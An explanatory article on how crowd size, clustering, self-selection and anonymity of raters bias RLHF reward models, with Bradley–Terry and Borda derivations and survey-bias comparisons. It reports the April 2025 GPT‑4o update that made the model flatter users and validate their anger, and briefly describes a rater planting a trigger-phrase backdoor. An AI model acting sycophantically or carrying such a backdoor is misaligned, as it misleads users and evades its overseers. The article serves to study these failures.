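# How crowd size and rater anonymity affect bias in human feedback used to train AI

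## How ratings become training data, and what size and anonymity mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it mostly on the language models behind chatbots. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers is better, so developers collect many of these choices and train the model to produce the kind of answers people favour. The raters who make the choices may be paid annotators, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. Few are named, and developers usually pool their choices as if one person had made them all.

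The number of raters and who knows their identities can both affect what the finished model favours. It is harder to say in which direction, partly because "crowd size" and "anonymity" can each mean several things.

For mathematics and code, developers can often train a model without human ratings by checking its answers automatically and rewarding correct ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on a family of openly released reward models, note that simple rules of this sort often fail to capture what people want. Much else, including advice, tone, politics and how much to hedge, therefore still depends on human judgement.

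### One comparison, from click to model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell their brother they won't lend him any more money. The model writes two replies. One is long and gentle, and the other gets to the refusal in two lines. A rater reads both and picks the gentle one. The developer stores the prompt and both replies, along with which one the rater picked.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test and collected rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts (a ranking of several outputs breaks down into pairs). It used these rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It then trained the policy, meaning the language model itself,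 to write responses that get high scores, using 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so any mistake it contains about what they want can pass into the policy.

Most developers connect scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model. It is the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

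P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, and y ≻ y′ means that a rater prefers y to y′. The score of y as a reply to x is r(x, y). The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers y, a one-point lead for y gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The lead can also be estimated from the ratings. If 60 of 100 raters pick the gentle reply, its estimated lead is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

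Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the stored choices as likely as possible. In practice the developer minimises a sum with one term for each comparison,

log( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ) ),

where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater turned down. The term is close to zero when the winner already scores far higher, and large when the scores have the pair the wrong way round.

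Neither formula has a variable for the rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer that people sometimes miss. When people want different things, the fitted scores are closer to an election result. Under ideal conditions, they rank responses by Borda score, a voting rule that here means the average chance that raters prefer a response to another one drawn from the candidates.

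The policy then trains on this objective:

maximise over π: E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x) ) ]

The policy is π, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses to prompt x. D is the collection of training prompts, and E means an average, first over prompts and then over the responses that the policy writes. The model before this stage of training is π_base. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from it: it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The strength β sets the price of drifting. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

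Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. With it, the ideal solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

so each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Dividing by a small β stretches the gaps between scores, and a modest lead among the raters can turn into near certainty in the model.

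### Three counts inside "crowd size"

A developer who reports a large crowd may mean many people in the pool, many ratings per item or many ratings per person. One of these numbers can rise while another falls.

At the small end of crowd size, Liu and colleagues used fewer than 20 trained annotators, helped by some of the researchers. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total and at least about 4,000 per person on average. The reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. Language models labelled or filtered most of these, guided by examples that the human annotators had verified and by a reward model trained on those examples. A small group therefore influenced a dataset hundreds of times larger than the one it annotated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

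The number of raters in a pool can overstate how many people supply most of the data. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions using a web browser, the developers recruited 56 contractors, 10 through one platform and 46 through another. The top five supplied about half the data, averaging around 10% each, while the other 51 averaged around 1% each.

Public datasets have since drawn on many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones, HH and PRISM. Anthropic collected HH to train helpful and harmless assistants, while PRISM centres on conversations about values.

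| Dataset | Comparisons | People in the pool | Raters per prompt | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | about 1,470 (mean) |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) |

For HH, we give the mean, which is the number of comparisons divided by the number of raters, because Zhang and colleagues list the median as unknown. The pool of raters in Community Alignment is about thirty times as large as in HH, but the number of comparisons is less than 50% higher, so the average rater made far fewer comparisons.

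The "raters per prompt" column matters at least as much as the headcount. PRISM drew on 1,500 people, but only one person judged each prompt. This is common. Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor label each comparison because a second opinion on an old item costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI's raters overlapped on only about 5% of tasks, which the company gave to ten people each to check quality.

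A single rating can be a poor guide to what the next rater would say. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers picking the best of four texts agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing. The reward model reduces this problem because it learns from many similar prompts at once, so better ratings on those prompts can outweigh a careless one. But with one rating per item, nobody can tell whether raters would have split evenly or all agreed on a particular prompt.

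OpenAI trains its models partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its public note on a flawed update. This pool of raters could be far larger than the pool behind any dataset in the table. But a chatbot's reply normally goes only to the person who asked, so the largest crowds also tend to give one rating per item. Each user also decides how many ratings to give.

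### Kinds of anonymity

Anonymity among raters means that raters do not know who the other raters are. Anonymity towards the organiser means that the organisation collecting the ratings does not know who is behind each account. Anonymous data are ratings stored without anything to show which ones came from the same person.

Any of these can hold without the others. OpenAI's contractors on the self-critiquing project discussed their tasks with the company over Slack, so they were not anonymous to the organiser. A company can know every rater from its payroll and still remove the labels that identify them from the data before training. It can also not know who the raters are but keep a pseudonym for each, a stable identifier that links one person's ratings without giving a name. Pseudonyms let an analyst distinguish forty thumbs-down ratings from one account from those of forty unhappy people,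 which anonymous data does not allow. However, a pseudonym only tracks an account, and one person can hold several if the organiser does not know who is behind them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observe that this is a real worry for votes over the internet but not for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands.

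Anonymity has a different meaning in voting theory. Conitzer and colleagues explain that a voting rule is anonymous if two voters can swap ballots without changing the result, whether or not anybody knows their names. The Bradley–Terry sum is anonymous in this sense, because the total stays the same if two raters exchange everything they submitted. In an ordinary election, where everyone casts one ballot, this gives every voter equal weight. But the Bradley–Terry sum has one term per comparison, so a contractor who submits ten times as many comparisons as another rater counts ten times as much. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether equal weight is the right goal here, since some raters may know more than others.

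No published experiment appears to vary rater anonymity inside an AI training pipeline. Evidence on how anonymity changes the way people rate comes from surveys, peer review and content moderation, so applying it to RLHF is an inference.

### What can go wrong with 100 votes

Suppose 100 people judge the same two replies in the example of the brother and the loan. Sixty prefer the gentle one and forty prefer the blunt one.

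Some raters will choose the wrong reply by mistake. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists fatigue and the influence of context among the reasons why a choice may not match what the rater wants. Suppose 60 raters prefer the gentle reply and 40 prefer the blunt one. If one in ten clicks the wrong reply, the gentle reply loses six votes and gains four, so the count becomes 58 to 42. This random error narrows the margin, but in a large enough crowd it doesn't change the winner.

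Suppose many of the sixty mistook length for kindness, and most of the 100 would have picked the blunt reply if they had read more slowly. That is a shared bias, an error or leaning that most raters have in common. Asking 10,000 people would measure the 60% more precisely but still pick the wrong reply. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the real example of raters who, when they have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints, can come to prefer evasive answers. Recruitment can also introduce a shared bias. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with the company's own researchers.

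Or suppose someone opens thirty accounts and votes for the blunt reply with each. The blunt reply now wins by 70 to 60. Capture here means that one person or a small coordinated group steers the aggregate away from what the other raters prefer. It doesn't require extra votes. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who plants a hidden fault in the model by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, though they say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

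The last failure is majority amplification, in which the trained model picks the majority's choice more often than the raters did. It can happen even when no rater makes a mistake or cheats. Suppose honest raters prefer the gentle reply 60 to 40, which gives a reward gap of 0.41, and the starting model writes the two replies equally often. If β is 1, the ideal trained policy writes the gentle reply 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become (60/40)^10, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes it 98% of the time.

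### Two expectations

One expectation is that size and anonymity keep individual raters from skewing the result. If the work is divided evenly, a rater with odd tastes or an agenda supplies a twentieth of the data in a pool of twenty and almost none in a pool of thousands. Raters who don't know one another have less chance to collude and nobody to defer to. Conitzer and colleagues add that input from diverse people makes it less likely that something important will be missed.

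The rival expectation is that large, anonymous crowds let popular opinion determine the result. A large pool reduces the influence of cranks, but also that of specialists and minorities. If the data include no names or pseudonyms, nobody can later give those specialists and minorities more weight. Both expectations may be right, since a bigger crowd reduces the influence of the thirty fake accounts but doesn't correct raters' taste for long replies.

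An episode at OpenAI gives the second expectation some support. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Nobody had rigged the clicks, but they were probably not the whole cause, because the company thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users'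 response, and later called that the wrong decision.

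## What a larger crowd corrects and what it leaves in place

Suppose a very large population of users would split 60 to 40 in favour of the gentle reply about the brother's loan. A developer who asks 100 of them at random might count 55 votes for it, or 66. This scatter comes from the luck of the draw, and its usual measure is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of the population that prefers the gentle reply, and n is the number of independent ratings of the pair. With 100 ratings the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.49. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many ratings.

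Much of the good reputation of crowds comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which Kohli (2026) restates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Under the theorem, if voters are each right more often than not and vote independently, the chance that their majority is right approaches 100% as their number grows. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better reply, a majority of 9 raters is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

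But suppose the raters tend to mistake length for kindness, so each has a 40% chance of picking the better reply. A majority vote of 9 raters is then right 27% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. With enough raters, the majority almost always picks the reply that each rater is slightly more likely to pick, whether or not it is the better one.

The expected squared error of an average separates the two parts:

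expected squared error = (shared bias)² + p(1 − p) / n

In this formula, p is the share that the raters' actual clicks would approach as n grows, and only the second term contains n. Suppose 60% of hurried raters pick the gentle reply, but only 45% would if they all read carefully, so the shared bias is 15 points. The typical error (the square root of the whole sum) is 15.8 points with 100 ratings and 15.0 with 10,000, while the 95% confidence interval shrinks from roughly 50–70% to 59–61%. Paying for the extra 9,900 ratings makes the developer much more confident that raters prefer the gentle reply, even though most would pick the other one if they read carefully.

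More ratings don't fully correct even purely careless errors. When one rater in ten misclicks, as in the earlier example, the gentle reply still loses two points, so the reward model learns a smaller gap between the replies than the raters feel.

Developers can also reduce scatter by getting more information from each person's answers. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions on social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a prior guess. The other used a model that had learned from earlier questions how a few people's answers relate to the wider spread of answers. On the 11-point scale, the learned method needed about 54%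 fewer people to predict equally well. It needed about 44% fewer when the researchers converted the answers to a 5-point scale, and almost no fewer when they reduced them to two options.

The reason is that simple averaging ignores some of the information in graded answers. To estimate the share of people who answer 3 or lower, for example, it counts the answers on each side of that cutoff but ignores how far they are from it. Yes-or-no answers don't contain this extra information. Most preference training asks raters only which of two replies is better, so cleverer pooling of those votes is unlikely to greatly reduce the number of raters needed. It also wouldn't reveal a bias that all the raters share. Kagrecha and colleagues drew both groups from the same 39 people, so a shared bias would appear both in the prediction and in the answers it had to match.

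### Raters who resemble one another

The square-root rule assumes independent ratings. Raters who work for the same contractor, read the same instructions and see the same material may make similar choices for reasons that have little to do with the replies. When they do, each additional rater adds less information than an independent one would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If N raters fall into equal groups (clusters) of m people, and each gives one rating, the effective sample size is

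N_eff = N / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

The correlation ρ measures how similar the answers of two people from the same group are. It is 0 when knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answers, and 1 when everyone in a group answers identically. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a ρ of 0.1. The effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If they favour a reply 60 to 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, whereas treating all 1,000 as independent would give 1.5.

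With ρ still at 0.1, the way a developer enlarges the pool makes a great difference:

| People in the pool | Grouping | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 groups of 200 | about 48 |
| 10,000 | 5 groups of 2,000 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 groups of 20 | about 345 |
| 1,000 | no grouping | 1,000 |

Hiring nine thousand more people through the same five contractors adds the equivalent of two independent raters. Spreading the original thousand over fifty contractors adds the equivalent of nearly three hundred, provided that people at different contractors judge independently.

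Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to a worry they call rater state bias. They suggest that raters who have spent weeks labelling violent or distressing text may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people in this condition, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the pooled share of ratings favouring that reply rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points.

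The 3-point shift stays the same however many raters the developer hires and whatever the value of ρ. It comes from a shared leaning, which moves the average, whereas correlation only widens the uncertainty around it. Either can occur without the other. A few tired people scattered across unconnected companies could bias the result without any clustering, and clustered raters could differ from one group to the next with no overall leaning. The reward model would learn the shift as a small score advantage, which the last stage of training could enlarge.

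The size of these effects in practice is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured", and their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrations. Their evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. That strain could affect preference data if the same workers rotate between those jobs and preference work, or if preference work itself includes prompts about suicide, abuse or violence. Public reporting doesn't establish how often either happens.

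An auditor with timestamps and rater identifiers could test the hypothesis by checking whether a person's choices drift during a session, and whether many people's choices shift together after an event such as a change in the instructions. If choices stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the rules, the hypothesis loses support. Its most direct prediction is that a preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, but only someone with a company's private records could test that. Comparing finished models would give weaker evidence, because a company may have made its model warm on purpose.

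Kohli provides a rough figure for human raters on a different task, using data with 100 people's labels per item on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Ten labels sampled per item were worth about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the design-effect formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, a range that includes the 0.1 used in the illustration. The similarity is only suggestive, because Kohli's figure reflects people getting the same hard items wrong, whereas the illustration concerns people with the same employer. Kohli also treats the majority label as correct, so a mistake that most people make is not counted as an error.

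Language models do worse by the same measure. Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes on the main dataset, and 2.0 on a task that asked which of two replies was better. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges' average correlation, ρ, was 0.39. At that level, adding more similar judges could never yield more than about 2.6 effective votes, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ when all the judges belong to one group. Better weighting of the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Many of these judges are no longer current, so the exact figures may have changed. Still, developers already use language models to label preference data on a large scale, as the Skywork team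 did, and a panel of several models may provide far less independent judgment than its size suggests.

### People who choose to answer

Both formulas so far concern raters a developer has recruited. Chatbot users choose whether to click thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the resulting error:

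sample average − population average = d × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

In this identity, f is the fraction of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population. Meng calls d the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion being measured. In a random sample, whether people answer doesn't depend on what they think, so d is close to zero. If supporters are more likely to answer than opponents, d is positive and the sample overstates support.

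The identity also gives the number of random answers that would be equally accurate:

n_eff ≈ f / ( (1 − f) × d² )

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested that d was about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were slightly less inclined to report their vote. Suppose about 2.3 million people, 1% of the roughly 231.6 million eligible voters, had answered. The effective sample size would be 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400. For an evenly divided electorate, the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 points and miss the true value by about 76 standard errors.

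Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) translates a correlation of 0.005 into a difference of 0.001 in the chance of answering. Since only 1% of people answer, about 9.5 in every 1,000 Trump voters respond, compared with 10.5 in every 1,000 others, so Trump voters are roughly a tenth less likely to take part. Differences of that size between groups seem quite ordinary.

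Meng's formula uses the fraction of the population that answered, not the total number of answers. If the population were ten times larger, with the same 1% responding and the same d, the 23 million answers would still have an effective sample size of about 400. The formula divides by the square of d, so halving d quadruples the effective sample size. For the same reason, Meng argues that analysts who combine sources should give a small, carefully drawn sample far more weight than its size would suggest.

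Suppose 10 million people see a chatbot's new style of reply and exactly half of them like it. Of those who like it, 1.2% click thumbs-up, and of those who don't, 0.8% click thumbs-down. The company collects 100,000 clicks, 60% of them positive, so its estimate of how many users like the style is 10 points too high. By the formula, the 100,000 clicks are about as accurate as 25 answers from users picked at random. These rates are invented, and the imbalance could as easily run the other way if annoyed users click more.

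The company could not discover the problem by studying the clicks. Everyone in the sample answered, so the sample contains no direct information on how answering relates to opinion. Meng could estimate d for 2016 because the election later provided a full vote count. Developers rarely get an equivalent count of what all their users would have said. Meng's identity also assumes that people report their opinions truthfully, so any bias from careless answers adds to the bias it measures from who answers.

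Official records of COVID-19 vaccinations made it possible to check the effect of self-selection in a large survey. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the official counts of first doses.

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
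| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the interval around the Facebook estimate was too narrow to see on a chart and far from the official figure. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in the official records, which are also imperfect.

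Recruitment explains part of the difference. Facebook showed its survey to active users, while Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The Facebook sample underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its weights did not correct for education. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its estimate was still off by 14 points. Adjusting for the characteristics an organisation records may therefore leave a good deal of selection bias.

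Delphi-Facebook's stated purpose was to compare places, times and groups, with caution advised for single estimates. But the error in its estimates of vaccination rates grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, which distorted the trend as well. Its ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed poorly with the official one in March and fairly well by May, so a biased crowd can sometimes rank things roughly correctly even when its estimates are wrong.

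The pattern recurred in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccine uptake by 37% on average between May and September 2021. A designed survey with 2,700 responses was off by 14%.

These surveys are indirect evidence about AI training because, unlike a question about vaccination, a preference between two chatbot replies may have no true answer. But the same arithmetic applies whenever a developer wants the average view of a population and hears only from people who volunteer their views.

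### Who sits on the panel

The experiment in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the choices that developers make. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and had them talk to 21 language models in November and December 2023. Participants chose their own topics, with some encouragement to discuss values and controversial issues. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The pool included two groups matched to the US and UK censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, though Kirk and colleagues found some remaining skew.

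They then simulated many small panels drawn from the American group. Each panel chose one model for everybody, the one its own members rated highest on average, and the researchers recorded how the wider group rated that model. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the whole group. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all at least 45.

Larger representative panels did better at choosing a model. For any target level of average satisfaction, a panel of 100 appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it. Smaller panels more often chose a poor model by chance, an error that adding people reduces. Even with 100 people, a lot of chance variation remained. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants from the full dataset and ranked the models by a different method, the scores of the top ten were fairly close together.

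The restricted panels had a problem that adding more people could not fix. A panel of 100 men chose models that suited the American sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. A panel of 100 white people appeared to choose better than the representative panel when judged by the average rating across the whole population, but they chose worse when judged by the ratings of non-white participants alone.

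A plausible reason is that white people make up most of the US population, so the overall average mostly reflects their satisfaction. Panels drawn only from that majority may also vary less from one to the next. A developer who checked only the overall average would conclude the all-white panel was an improvement.

Even a perfectly representative panel of any size would leave some people dissatisfied, because it must choose one model for everyone. When participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, so most people would have chosen a different one.

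The UK results were similar, as were those from a version that filled in missing ratings statistically. Kirk and colleagues still give several reasons for caution. The census-matched groups are small and may be unrepresentative in ways nobody recorded, so some differences could be noise. People from different groups also talked about different things, so it's unclear from the experiment whether they wanted different answers or had asked different questions.

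The models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and small open models such as Zephyr-7b, have also long since been overtaken by newer systems, so the rankings don't show what people would choose now. If current models differ less in ways that users notice, the choice of panel might matter less too. The panels also chose among finished models, and training a model on the same ratings could produce larger or smaller differences between groups.

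### The GPT‑4o update

A developer who recruits a panel to match the census has some control over who takes part. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by contrast, came from whichever users chose to click, out of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in spring 2025. The ratings also recorded approval at the moment of reading, and users may judge advice about a divorce or a job differently a month later.

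During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The thumbs signal in the April 2025 update was one of these. OpenAI said a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. It attributed the problem to the balance between the primary signal, which had kept flattery in check, and what the update added.

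In an invented example, a flattering reply scores one point below an honest one on the primary signal and two points above it on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering reply is 0.7 points behind overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead, so the model learns to flatter even though the scores on each signal are the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

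The company's tests had a similar weakness. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its A/B test with users measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward agreement when they click, the same bias will affect both the training data and the test, and the results will suggest that training worked. A bigger test would have made those results more precise without removing the bias.

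The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this version of GPT‑4o, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

It is uncertain how much of the failure came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also made other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The company called its assessment early and described user feedback only as having likely amplified the shift. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two posts reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The episode is therefore consistent with a shared bias that a vast crowd could not average away, but it doesn't isolate that bias as the cause.

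As one remedy, OpenAI promised more ways for users to try models before release, including an opt-in test phase. That brings in more opinions, but again from volunteers, so their selection could bias the result in the way Meng describes. OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and treat bad behaviour as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. A sycophancy test can catch a flattering reply even if every user in the sample liked it.

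## What a reward model computes from pooled votes

Suppose a developer's raters are a perfect sample of its users, read carefully, answer honestly, and are numerous enough that chance no longer matters. They will still disagree about some replies, but a reward model gives each reply only one score, so fitting the model settles these disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method does this by ranking replies by Borda score, which is a reply's average win rate against the other candidates.

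### From votes to scores

Take one prompt with a fixed set of candidate responses, and write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and every pair comes up equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means minimising

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. This is the same loss as before, with shares of raters in place of single choices.

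To find the minimum, consider how the loss changes when the score of y rises slightly and the other scores stay put. Each rival z contributes

σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the win rate that the scores predict for y against z, minus the win rate that y actually had. At the minimum, the contributions from all the rivals add up to zero, so

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y ≻ z).

If we divide both sides by the number of rivals, the left side becomes the average predicted win rate of y and the right side becomes its Borda score. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every response's average win rate, although the win rates they predict for individual pairs can be wrong.

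The last step is to show that the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores. We add one half to each side, as if y had also been compared with itself and tied. The left side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates, including y. This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

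This argument holds even if raters do not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a version for candidates that appear unequally often, in which each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears.

The fit can fail to converge if every rater prefers one response to all the others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows. A small penalty on large scores, with strength λ, prevents this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that each response's actual average win rate then equals its predicted average plus λ times its score, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

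The proof also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the rest. Real reward models use parameters shared across all prompts and score text that nobody has compared, so the Borda result describes them only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked it in a small synthetic test where some options were worth either a lot or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the options' average value.

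### A third reply changes the winner

In the example of the brother and the loan, 60% of raters prefer the long, gentle reply (A) to the blunt two-line refusal (B). Suppose there is also a third reply (C) that reads only "Tell him no". The 60% want warmth, so they rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% dislike long replies, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

The Borda scores are:

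- gentle (A): (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- blunt (B): (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- curt (C): (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The blunt reply wins, although 60% of raters prefer the gentle one to it. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response's tie with itself, which gives 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 and the same order.) Solving for the fitted scores gives 1.55 for the blunt reply and 1.24 for the gentle one, with the curt one set at 0. These scores imply the following win rates:

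| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle against blunt | 60% | 42% |
| Gentle against curt | 60% | 78% |
| Blunt against curt | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction in the table is off by about 18 points, but the average prediction for each reply is exactly right. The gentle reply, for example, averages 60% in both columns.

If the developer removes the curt reply, only the 60–40 split between the gentle and blunt replies remains, and the gentle reply leads by 0.41 instead of trailing by 0.31. No rater changed their mind about those two replies, and no rater liked the curt one best. Including the curt reply helps the blunt one because everyone prefers the blunt reply to the curt one, while 40% of raters prefer the curt reply to the gentle one.

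The result also depends on how often the curt reply appears. If the developer draws both replies in each comparison at random from a pool of candidates, the gentle reply wins if the curt one makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and the blunt reply wins if the curt one makes up more. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split but would not change this threshold.

The blunt reply is everybody's first or second choice, while the gentle one comes last for 40% of raters. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. It can protect a minority from a reply they strongly dislike, but the classic complaint is that it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The majority's favourite loses in this example, so a larger crowd doesn't simply let the majority decide.

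Reward models for language show some evidence of compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no label showing which standard applied. They then tested it on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
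|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of cases. A developer who cared most about safety might reject that compromise. The experiment doesn't test the Borda ranking directly. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values, and GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data because the original prompts made it too easy to tell which standard applied.

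### Majority winners and unanimous choices

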